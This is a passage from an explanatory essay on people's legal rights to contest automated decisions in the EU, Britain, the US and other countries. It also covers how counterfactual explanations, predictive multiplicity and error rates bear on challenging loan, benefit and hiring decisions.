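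The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and the number of decisions they reversed after complaints. The largest platforms must break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. A Maltese speaker can therefore check for signs that the software makes more mistakes on posts in Maltese, without filing a complaint.

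This breakdown is the closest these laws come to a public error rate for a group. But Arabic is not an official language of any member state, so the breakdown leaves out many users whose posts the software might misread. Platforms can also choose how to measure accuracy. If a platform counts only the decisions it reversed on appeal, a language group that rarely appeals will appear to have few errors.

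The Platform Work Directive applies to companies such as Uber and to food delivery services. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, and the company must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the company must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the company must correct it or compensate the worker. But a directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states had to pass by 2 December 2026, so workers in a country that missed the deadline may have to wait for these rights.

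The directive also requires companies to evaluate, at least every two years, how their automated systems affect individual workers, including their equal treatment. Workers' representatives take part in the evaluation and receive the results, which workers can also request. Drivers could use this to ask what share of suspensions in each group turned out to be mistaken. The directive does not require companies to calculate this, so whether drivers get an answer will depend on how hard their representatives press for it.

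### Britain's weaker prohibition

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version with Articles 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. Firms and public bodies may now make significant decisions by automated means in most circumstances, even if none of the old article's three exceptions applies. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health.

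In return, the institution must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards are wider than those in Article 22 because they also cover decisions that a law authorises. But they apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so a broad definition could exclude many decisions from the safeguards without a new Act of Parliament.

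The larger change is from a prohibition, which protects people whether or not they complain, to a set of rights that people have to exercise. A right to contest does more for groups whose members file challenges more often. Britain's approach makes sense if automated decisions are usually good and the people they wrong can realistically object, but the evidence on who files challenges gives little reason to assume that those people can.

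In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of both houses of Parliament, described the wider law as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no body to coordinate them, so that some people harmed by AI cannot get redress. People are often unaware that AI is affecting them, and the risks are greatest for groups that are already marginalised. The committee also objected that powerful developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations may be less able to find or prevent a fault. It called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator with strong sanctions.

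The committee's point about awareness especially weakens an approach that relies on individual challenges. A regulator could examine a system without waiting for a complaint, and could compare the system's errors across groups if Parliament gave it the power to demand the records. A British benefit claimant can now learn more about how DWP's model treats people of her nationality from the department's fairness assessment than from any request about her own case. Neither version of Article 22 required DWP to publish that assessment.

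## What rights to contest do US statutes and other countries give?

The United States has no general counterpart to the GDPR. Congress gave people rights against certain private decisions one industry at a time, starting with credit in the 1970s. States have only recently begun to pass broader laws on automated decisions. Two of the broadest, in Colorado and California, apply from 1 January 2027.

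### The credit model

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers companies that compile reports on people for lenders, landlords, insurers and employers. A lender that turns someone down because of such a report must tell her which company supplied it. She can get a free copy and dispute anything in it. The company normally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete whatever it cannot verify. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give its main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons have to be specific, so citing "internal standards" or a score that was too low isn't enough. People can sue for damages under both acts.

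These rights work best when personal data is wrong. In a 2012 study for Congress, the Federal Trade Commission helped about 1,000 people check their credit reports. One in five got a report corrected after a dispute, and about one in twenty moved into a better risk category. Unlike ordinary dispute figures, the study measures how common errors are, because the researchers helped every participant look for them.

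As Citron and Pasquale objected, a borrower can dispute her credit history but not the way a company turns it into a score. She also can't find out whether the lender refuses reliable borrowers from her group more often than those from other groups. The lender may not know either, because federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask applicants about race outside mortgages. Mortgage lenders must record race and report their refusals, and much of this data is public. A refused mortgage applicant can get reasons for her own refusal under one statute, and researchers can compare refusal rates between groups using data collected under another. But the public data don't show which refused applicants would have repaid.

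A lawsuit against Eightfold, which makes software that rates job applicants, concerns whether this older model also covers hiring scores. Two applicants sued in California in January 2026, arguing that Eightfold is a reporting company under the Fair Credit Reporting Act because it gathers information about applicants and sells employers a score for each one. The federal consumer finance regulator took a similar view of hiring scores in 2024, in guidance it withdrew the next year. Eightfold replied that it uses data that applicants chose to share or that employers supplied. This matters because a firm that only processes an employer's own files looks less like a reporting company. If the applicants are right, an employer would have to show an applicant her report before rejecting her because of it, so she could correct a mistake while the job was still open.

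### Colorado's right to a review

On 14 May 2026 Colorado's governor signed an act that extends similar rights well beyond credit. It had passed the senate 34–1 and the house 57–6, according to the official summary and voting record, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even if a person makes the final decision, as long as the software's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

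A company that makes an adverse decision with such software has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language and to explain the person's rights. The person can then ask for their data, correct factual mistakes in it, and ask for meaningful human review. Under the act, the reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, be trained in how to review it, consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and know the main factors behind the output. The reviewer may not simply "default to the system output".

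The act leaves the details to the state attorney general, whose office published a first draft of the rules in August. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require a company to give its principal reasons and disclose any risk score it relied on. "Credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough as reasons but "internal standards" would not, which is almost the same distinction that federal credit rules make. If a fact came from a third party and the company had no documents to support it, the person's own word would be enough to establish that it was wrong.

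The draft would also make reviews more independent. Whenever feasible, the reviewer would have to be someone other than the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. The reviewer could not use automated tools, and the company would have 45 days to respond with reasons specific to the evidence. In one of the draft's examples, a property company refuses to renew a tenant's lease because its software found violations on her record. The record omits that investigators cleared her of some of them. The software cannot take this into account, so the reviewer has to read her evidence rather than rerun the software.

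### Where the right runs out

Companies must offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft lists seven factors for judging this, including the harm to the person, the size of the company and the cost of the review. The company must prove that a review would be unreasonable. If the harm is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing, the draft presumes that a review is reasonable. A refused job applicant may not benefit from this presumption. The company can also weigh the full cost of examining its model against the benefit to her alone, which is the problem Citron identified in the *Mathews* test.

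The act also does not require companies to correct predictions, scores or opinions, so an applicant whose data are accurate but whose score is wrong must rely on human review. One of the draft's examples suggests that this review might involve very little. A shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card, and the reviewer need only confirm that the software worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off. This seems to conflict with the act's own requirement to consider primary evidence. It also means that a model whose design produces wrong results for many people could pass every review.

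The act's exemptions exclude many of the decisions discussed so far. It does not cover technologies used for fraud prevention, so it would probably not have applied to Michigan's MiDAS or a model like DWP's. Organisations covered by federal health privacy law, including health insurers, are exempt from most of its duties except when they act as employers. Other insurers count as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's separate insurance rules on algorithms. The act covers decisions about public benefits, but its duties fall on any "person doing business in Colorado", so a state agency could argue that they don't apply to it.

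Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, a company that breaks it normally gets 60 days to fix the violation, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. If a company took 30 days to send a notice, 45 to answer a request for review and 60 to fix a violation, the attorney general could not sue for at least 135 days, by which time a flat that an applicant was refused would probably have gone to someone else. The legislature gave the attorney general's office $46,190 for the first year of this work, assuming it would take two-fifths of one extra employee's time.

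A company also has little incentive to make its notices equally clear to everyone. The act requires notices that people with limited English can reasonably understand, but the August draft would require them only in languages the company already uses with its customers. A landlord who does business only in English could apparently send every refusal in English.

### What Colorado gave up

The 2026 act replaced SB 24-205, which Colorado passed in 2024 but never put into effect. SB 24-205 would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Companies would have had to assess each high-risk system every year, including its risk of discriminating, and report any discrimination they found to the attorney general. The law would also have given individuals the right to learn the principal reasons for an adverse decision, correct their data, and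 appeal to a human where technically feasible.

The new act drops the first half. The law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) lists risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care among the omissions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) calls the new individual rights "enhanced", which is partly true because the act defines human review much more fully. But "commercially reasonable" gives a company more excuses than "technically feasible" did, and the new act no longer expressly requires reasons. The August draft restores that requirement, so the right to reasons now depends on the attorney general's rules.

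People can still sue under existing discrimination laws, and the act divides liability between a system's developer and the company that uses it according to fault. But a claimant must first find the disparity, and the act will give her little help with that. The attorney general must report each year on enforcement, including the number of lawsuits filed and of companies given time to fix a violation, but the act requires no report on how many people asked for a review or how many won. The August draft would make companies keep a record of each review, so a company that knew its applicants' race or sex could compare reversal rates between groups, though nothing requires it to. A separate Colorado privacy law does make some companies disclose *whether* they have evaluated a system for bias, as Davis Wright Tremaine note, but the new act does not specify how the two laws fit together.

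### The lawsuit and the unfinished rules

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 act on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department filed its own complaint on 24 April, according to Gibson (2026), in *xAI v. Weiser*. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the department had never before intervened against a state AI law. An executive order from December 2025 had already created a task force to challenge such laws. The order named Colorado's law, claiming that it might force AI models "to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

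Only Congress or a court can override a state law, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The new act should also be easier to defend, because it drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination that the executive order targeted.

The lawsuit could still delay the new rights. All sides asked the court to pause the case while the legislature rewrote the law, and a magistrate judge agreed. His order bars the attorney general from penalising or investigating any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*). The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session, including the new act. In October, Mills (2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*) reported that enforcement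 was still suspended. If that remains true in January, a landlord could ignore a tenant's request for a review and never face a penalty, because only the attorney general can enforce the act.

The rules are also unsettled. The deadline for adopting them is 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. In August, regulators had not yet settled how much a tool must influence a decision for the act to cover it. They asked the public to choose between two tests, and the test they adopt will determine whether the act covers some of the most common recruiting tools, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026).

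The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued that parts of the draft still went beyond the act and asked for at least a year to comply after the final rules. The attorney general has promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw reasonably objects that a company can't plan around such a promise, but a refused applicant can't either, because she can't know whether the attorney general will consider her case egregious enough. Consumer groups including EPIC wanted stronger rules. In Contestability's comment, *Making review rights usable*, the researcher Kerry Thornhill asked for reasons specific to each decision and records of what each reviewer considered.

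### California's narrower rules

California's regulations under its consumer privacy law also apply from January. The table draws on Zweifel-Keegan's comparison in *A view from DC* (2026).

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone doing business in the state, including nonprofits | Businesses above a threshold, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or data on 100,000 people |
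| Role of the software | Materially influences the decision | Substantially replaces human decision-making |
| Insurance and public benefits | Covered, with exemptions | Not covered |
| Before the decision | A general notice, which can be a public posting | A detailed notice |
| After an adverse decision | Correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable | Access to the output and how the business used it |
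| Right to avoid or challenge automation | Review afterwards | Either an opt-out beforehand or a human appeal afterwards |

The difference in the second row matters most. California's rules do not apply to a bank if an employee knows how to interpret the score, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. In Colorado, the same bank would still have to give the applicant a notice and, where reasonable, a review. Where California's rules apply, they can give people stronger rights than Colorado's. A person who opts out gets a decision by another process before any harm is done, and a business that offers an appeal instead of an opt-out must use a reviewer who can overturn the decision.

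But a business need not offer either if it uses the software in hiring or admissions solely to assess how well someone would perform, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 30% of the qualified applicants in every group. If the employer can maintain that the tool works, it can cite the equal rates to deny all those applicants an appeal. Equal error rates are a poor reason to deny appeals, because they don't help a qualified applicant who missed out on a job, and without appeals the employer is less likely to discover that the tool works badly.

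From July 2027, California's SB 947 will regulate how employers use automated systems to dismiss and discipline workers. Treating these decisions separately from hiring makes sense because a worker who loses her wages by mistake is in much the same position as the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*.

### New York's audit without an appeal

New York City took the opposite approach from Colorado's new act. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio,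 so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

The audit doesn't measure wrong adverse decisions. As with the four-fifths test, the ratio can be a perfect 1.0 even if the employer rejects qualified applicants from one group twice as often as those from another. To detect this, an auditor would need to know which rejected applicants were qualified. Appeals could supply some of this information, but the city's law doesn't provide for them. The employer must notify applicants of the tool at least ten business days in advance and tell them how to request an alternative process, but it can refuse the request. Rejected applicants have no right to reasons or a review.

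Compliance appears to have been poor. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audits for only 18. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because it applies only to tools that largely determine the outcome, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. The state comptroller's 2025 audit is stronger evidence. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

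A rejected applicant in New York might learn that a tool selects people like her half as often as others. That could support a discrimination claim, but it won't get her application reconsidered. In Colorado she may be able to have a person review the decision, but the law doesn't require that she or the reviewer see a comparison between groups. Colorado's 2024 act would have given her both the comparison and the review.

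### Rules for government agencies, and three other countries

Federal policy has changed in a similar way to Colorado's. In 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies to check whether AI systems that affect people's rights perform significantly worse for some demographic groups. A replacement memorandum in April 2025 dropped that instruction, though agencies must still consider effects on civil rights. It kept a requirement to offer people affected by high-impact systems timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. Claimants can't sue to enforce these instructions, and the instructions don't bind states, which run unemployment insurance and Medicaid.

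Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which most federal departments have had to follow since 2020, requires departments both to test their data for bias and to tell people how to challenge decisions. Departments must also publish an impact assessment and explain their decisions. For systems with the greatest potential impact, a human must make the final decision. But the directive is an internal government policy that does not apply to private firms or the provinces, and it requires departments to tell people about existing appeals without creating new ones.

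Australia will require much less. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its privacy law must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant automated decisions they make and what kinds of personal information they use in them. The duty does not include a right to reasons or a review. It might have alerted people to a scheme like Robodebt, but recipients who read that the department used income data would not have learned that it was averaging their income.

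Brazil's data protection law gives people a right to have a company or public body review decisions made solely by automated means, including credit scores. In 2019 Brazil removed the requirement that a human conduct the review, so the review may also be automated. The person can also ask for the criteria behind the decision. If the company refuses, citing trade secrecy, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination but does not have to. One person's request can therefore lead to an examination of how the system treats groups.

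## What must a person be told in order to contest a decision?

Laws on automated decisions increasingly entitle people to an explanation, but an explanation can be true and clear without helping them contest the decision. A loan applicant who is told that she would have been approved with a higher income learns what would improve her chances next time, but not whether the bank was wrong to refuse her.

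### The hope for explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that institutions give people counterfactual explanations, which state how a person's data would have had to differ for the decision to change (for example, "you would have got the loan if your income had been £2,000 higher"). A computer finds the explanation by searching for a small change to the person's data that reverses the decision, so the institution can keep the model secret.

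Wachter and colleagues hoped counterfactual explanations would help people contest decisions as well as improve their prospects. An institution may hold tens of thousands of facts about someone. European law lets her correct the wrong ones, but in their reading it did not oblige the institution to say which ones mattered. The EU's highest court has since required explanations of individual decisions, in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. A counterfactual narrows down which facts she needs to check. If a bank cites her low income and has recorded that income incorrectly, she has a case. Wachter and colleagues also noted that an explanation's value depends on how the decision is reviewed. If an official starts afresh and ignores the computer's output, an explanation of that output hardly matters, but if the computer runs again on corrected data, the person needs to know which data to correct.

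Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, pointed out that the income example works only because the data are wrong. If the data are correct, the borrower has to judge whether the bank's rule is a good one, and she learns only what the rule is from an explanation. People usually make that judgment by intuition. In one case, researchers found that a model had learned to treat asthma as a sign that a pneumonia patient was less likely to die. Asthma patients in the data had done better because they went to hospital sooner and doctors treated them faster. Anyone who knows a little about asthma can see that the rule is dangerous.

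But if the model had linked survival to skin cancer instead, even a doctor might not have known what to think. Machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns nobody expected, and intuition is least reliable for judging those patterns.

### What it means for a decision to be wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what a conflict between an explanation and someone's intuition can prove. They distinguish three versions of a decision, where 1 means that the bank lends and 0 that it refuses:

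- The normatively correct decision is d\* = y, where y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not.
- The epistemically correct decision is d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here x stands for the true facts about her that the bank considers, p(x) for the real probability that someone with those facts repays, and τ for the bank's threshold.
- The actual decision is d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise. The bank has only its recorded facts x̃ and its model's estimate p̂.

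"Normatively" refers to the bank's own aims, not to justice in general. Suppose the threshold for a loan is an 80% chance of repayment, and an applicant would repay. If 85% of people with her facts repay but the model estimates 76%, the refusal is wrong in both senses. If only 70% of them repay, the refusal is epistemically correct but still normatively wrong, because she would repay even though her circumstances suggest too high a risk.

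This gives four levels of contestability. "Nearby" means within a chosen small distance of the applicant's own data.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision about her doesn't match what she would really do | New evidence that outweighs the old |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true facts justify a different decision | Incorrect data, or disagreement between equally good models |
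| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about some nearby set of facts | A counterfactual or an Anchor, with a correct intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for some nearby set of facts | LIME, with a correct intuition |

If the bank's data are accurate, epistemic contestability implies somewhere contestability, which implies somewhere inaccuracy. The standard explanations are weak evidence because the reverse doesn't hold.

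### Three explanations of one refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, on a German dataset of 1,000 borrowers. The tree refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344. The counterfactual explanation was that the tree would have accepted her if she had asked for 1,382.

It is absurd for the tree to refuse her a loan of 1,344 but approve one of 1,382. If two nearly identical applications deserve the same answer, one of these answers must be wrong, but the explanation doesn't show which. Perhaps the bank should have lent her 1,344, or perhaps it should refuse 1,382 as well. Nearly identical applications don't always deserve the same answer, though, since a bank may rightly lend to someone aged 18 and refuse an otherwise identical applicant aged 17.

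LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, feeds the model many slightly altered versions of the application and fits a simple weighted sum to its estimates. Each weight indicates whether a fact raised or lowered the estimate. For the same applicant, the requested amount had a positive weight, which implies that borrowing more would make her more likely to repay. If the weighted sum fits the model closely enough, this proves that some of the model's estimates for similar applications are wrong, but not that any decision is wrong. Suppose the true chance of repayment falls from 60% to 59% as the amount rises, while the model's estimate rises from 61% to 62%. With a threshold of 80%, every refusal in that range is still correct.

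An Anchor is a set of conditions under which the model nearly always reaches the same decision for similar people. For a different refusal in the same data, the conditions were roughly that the applicant had a low current account balance and wanted a loan for more than 31 months. Suppose the first applicant receives this Anchor too, and an experienced loan officer knows that people with good savings repay even long loans. Some people who meet the Anchor's conditions have good savings, so the model must be refusing some people it should accept, but the applicant isn't one of them if she has little in savings.

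If she does have good savings, though, her case is much stronger than the argument about Anchors suggests. The officer's rule covers her, so if the rule is correct, the decision to refuse her was wrong, and she doesn't need the Anchor to prove it. Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample concerns a person just outside the rule, so it shows that Anchors add little but not that reasons add little.

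The German example also doesn't show how often real lenders' models behave like this. The tree classified 68% of applicants correctly, whereas a bank that lent to everyone would have been correct for 70%. A much simpler tree scored 73%. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, prefer models that people can read directly to explanations produced afterwards, and warn that this choice can reduce accuracy. In this case, choosing the simpler tree would not have reduced it. With a readable model an applicant can at least redo the calculation, although she still can't tell whether the model's rules are sound.

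How much the argument matters in practice depends on what the evidence must justify. Huang and Grote distinguish a triggering standard, under which the evidence need only justify a review, from an overturn standard, under which it must justify reversing the decision. Evidence of an error somewhere nearby cannot meet the overturn standard. It can't always meet the triggering standard either, because most models make errors somewhere, and if any such error were enough, nearly everybody could demand a review. But the counterfactual about 1,382 is more specific. It leaves two possible mistakes, one of which is the decision to refuse the applicant, and that seems enough reason for someone to look at her file.

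### When equally accurate models disagree

Some of the choices made in building a model are arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the training. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different predictions for the same person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. According to *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), earlier work has shown that competing models are inevitable when data are finite.

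Suppose a bank could have used any of five equally accurate models, which estimate an applicant's chance of repaying at 86%, 84%, 83%, 78% and 76%. The bank lends only when the estimate is above 80%. It happens to use the model that gives 78%, so it refuses her the loan, though three of the other four would have led it to approve.

Suppose three of a bank's five models would approve a woman's loan application and two would refuse it. If the correct decision is to lend, two models are wrong, and if it is to refuse, three are. Either way, at least 40% of the models are wrong about her, assuming that the bank's data are accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, in general, the probability that a randomly chosen model decides wrongly about a person is at least the share of models that approve or the share that refuse, whichever is smaller. They want institutions to report this minimum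 to each person.

The figure doesn't show whether most models would approve or refuse the applicant. It is 10% if 90 of 100 models would approve her and the bank's model is one of the ten that refuse, but it is also 10% if 90 refuse and ten approve. She has a far stronger claim in the first case, so the bank should tell her what share of the models would have approved the loan.

Models can also agree on a wrong decision, because they all learn from the same data. If they all predict the cost of care instead of the need for it, they may all underestimate how much care the same Black patients need, and those patients will have no disagreement between models to cite when they contest the decision.

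Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, come close to saying that disagreement should favour the person when the stakes are high. They argue that an institution shouldn't presume that a generally accurate rule suits the person in front of it. Before harming her, it should take enough care to rule out that she is an exception, and the more serious the harm, the more certain it should be. She doesn't have to prove a mistake to have a complaint. If a judge sentenced people by tossing a coin, every defendant would have a complaint, including those who happened to get the right sentence.

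For the loan, the answer depends on how much the models disagree. If the bank earns $500 on a good loan and loses $2,000 on a bad one, it breaks even at its threshold of 80%. At 78% it expects to lose $50, and at 81.4%, the average of the five estimates, it expects to gain $35. The loan may matter a great deal to the applicant, and the bank gives up almost nothing by granting it. But if the estimates ran from 40% to 95%, lending could be expensive, and the bank should find out more about her before deciding. A general rule of favouring borderline applicants also has a limit, because it lowers the threshold and so creates new borderline applicants.

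A person accused of fraud has a stronger case. If equally good models disagree about whether a claimant is suspicious, the agency can check further before it takes any money, and she should not have to clear her name because of a random number. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes the wider concern that such decisions are hard to justify when they depend on which of several defensible models an institution chose.

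Cen and Raghavan say that the right they propose would shift the burden of proof to the institution, but their suggested procedure does this only in part. It borrows the three steps of an American disparate impact case, so the claimant must first show that the institution failed to weigh the harm, her individual circumstances or the uncertainty. She could hardly do that without being told how uncertain the prediction was. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, 2026) proposes measures of how much models' predictions about one individual conflict, but would have developers report them to the institutions that use the system. An institution might then know that a refusal was close to arbitrary without the applicant knowing it.

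Institutions can also reduce the disagreement between models. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which concerns medical decisions, finds that comparing several models can make predictions more stable and accurate, and that the predictions of more complex models differ less where the complexity improves accuracy. A bank that averaged its five models' predictions would have lent to the applicant without an appeal.

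### Wrong data and missing evidence

A decision is simplest to contest when it is based on incorrect data. If a person proves that a bank had her data wrong, and its model would approve her with the correct data, the bank can reject her challenge only by doubting its model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see their data and run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

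They call a fact neglected overruling evidence if the model never considered it and it would change the decision. For example, a model may be correct given the data it has, but not take into account that an applicant has just signed a contract for a permanent job. In their notation, E is overruling evidence if the correct decision based on x alone differs from the correct decision based on x and E.

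Suppose 100 applicants look identical to the bank and 70 of them would repay. If the bank lends only to applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying, it refuses all 100, 70 of them wrongly. Now suppose that 50 of them have permanent contracts, and that 45 of these 50 would repay, compared with 25 of the other 50. If the bank takes contracts into account, it lends to the 50 who have them and makes 30 mistakes (5 bad loans and 25 wrongful refusals) instead of 70.

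Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, if the predictions are as good as the evidence allows. Strictly, this holds for a threshold of 50%. A bank that lends only when the chance of repayment is at least 80% treats a bad loan as four times as harmful as a wrongful refusal, and more evidence might lead it to wrongly refuse more applicants. The expected total harm does not increase, so the argument for considering new evidence still holds.

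In practice, the bank usually has no model that includes E, so the applicant has to persuade somebody that a contract makes enough difference, and the outcome depends on negotiation. The proof also assumes that the bank learns E about everyone, but the right to submit evidence most helps people who already know what counts as evidence. If half the people with contracts in one group don't know that they can submit them, the bank will treat that half as if they had no contracts.

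### What one counterfactual misses

Huang and Grote define contestability as giving a person information she can use to demand that the institution revoke its decision. This definition covers what she knows but not whether anyone will listen. They then test counterfactuals against several kinds of wrong decision.

Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests, which led to a discrimination lawsuit. The most useful counterfactual explanation for him is that a better test score would have got him an interview. To contest the rejections, he must also show that his condition lowered his score and had little to do with the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support him, but the same explanation might be useless to an applicant without such reports.

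Some discrimination appears only when several characteristics are changed at once. A model might reject a black woman, and also reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Ruling this out requires testing every combination of the relevant characteristics, which means 7 combinations for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten. An institution that chooses one counterfactual to disclose can easily choose one that doesn't reveal the discrimination.

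In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. The link is reasonable in general, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the reasoning doesn't apply to him. If the model is 95% accurate, he has to argue that he is among the 5% it gets wrong. The counterfactual about his diet gives him a good argument, but only if he knows how diet, iron and thalassemia are connected.

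Counterfactuals are least efficient for clerical errors, like the overstated debt ratio that lost Aisha her mortgage, because these errors can occur anywhere in a record.

### A limited number of questions

Huang and Grote propose that people choose the counterfactuals themselves and test a limited number of them on the model. Behm could ask what would have happened with a higher test score. Aisha could enter her true finances, and if the model approved her, she would know that the bank's record contained an error, even before seeing it. A case worker with legal and technical knowledge would help people choose their questions, as a doctor asks about habits the patient hadn't thought to mention.

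The idea has an important gap because it can miss discrimination. A query can change only facts that the model uses, and many models, including COMPAS, leave out race. Changing a defendant's race would then not affect the result, even if other facts, such as a postcode, stood in for it.

Critics of such disclosure worry about privacy and trade secrets. With enough answers from a model, an outsider can reconstruct it or infer sensitive information from it. If a lender scores people with a weighted sum of ten facts and returns exact scores, eleven well-chosen queries reveal the whole formula. Huang and Grote reply that institutions can limit the number of queries and use privacy-preserving methods, but they accept that each restriction also makes a useful discovery less likely. Answering only "approved" or "refused" would reveal much less, though applicants could still pool their answers. Freiesleben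 and colleagues are stricter about secrecy and cost. They doubt that an institution should automate a decision at all if it cannot give people what they need to contest it.

That reply is convincing for a benefit that someone needs to live on, but less convincing for a small shop's credit card, where the alternative to a secret model may be no credit.

Gaming is a more serious objection. People who know how a model works can change what it measures without becoming more creditworthy, and Huang and Grote concede that privileged people are better placed to do so. They answer that the critics' alternatives, such as leaving safety checks to independent institutions, take away the individual's own means of acting, but this doesn't reduce gaming. A better answer is to allow queries only after an adverse decision and to check the facts the person relies on. She can't change last year's income, and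 proving that the bank misrecorded it isn't gaming. The objection still applies to fraud detection, because a fraudster could use the answers to prepare the next claim. Even then, an agency can show a claimant her data and tell her what it suspects.

### The error rate for people like her

None of these proposals gives a person the error rate for people like her. She rarely learns it any other way, and a lender may not know it.

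The German loan data illustrate how such a figure could help. The test set is a fifth of the borrowers, or 200 applicants, of whom 140 were good risks. The complicated tree refused 26.4% of the good risks and classified 68% of all applicants correctly. It therefore refused 37 people wrongly and 33 rightly, so 53% of its refusals were wrong.

An applicant who knew that 37 of the 70 refused applicants were good risks would have better reason to doubt her refusal than LIME could give her. But all 70 could cite that figure, and a bank that reversed every refusal would also lend to the 33 bad risks. The figure is a much better argument for replacing the tree with the simpler one, which refused only 10 good risks but accepted 44 bad risks instead of 27.

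A rate for a narrower group would fit the applicant better, but she belongs to many groups, and the tree might do badly with self-employed people and well with people her age. Narrower groups also have fewer cases to count, and a rate based on 20 refusals could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

The same weakness affects institutions that answer an individual challenge by citing their overall accuracy. In *Loomis*, the court accepted COMPAS's use of gender because it made the scores more accurate. Cen and Raghavan object that accuracy is an average, so it could not establish that the score suited Loomis. By the same reasoning, a person can't win a challenge by citing a high error rate, at least while they have to prove that the decision was wrong.

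When the institution has to prove its case, the error rate can decide an individual's case. In the hypothetical example of benefit requests at the start, 350 of the 500 flags were wrong. If an agency accuses a claimant of fraud based only on such a flag, its evidence is wrong 70% of the time. The claimant shouldn't need an explanation of the model to win, but someone does need to tell her the error rate.

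## Does human review correct the errors?

Laws on automated decisions often use one phrase, such as "human review" or "human intervention", for three different procedures. In a sign-off, an official approves each output before it takes effect. In an assisted decision, an official sees the score and decides the case. In a reconsideration, someone reviews a decision because the affected person has challenged it. Colorado's definition of meaningful human review concerns reconsideration, whereas the Dutch regulator fined Uber for letting software make the original decisions.

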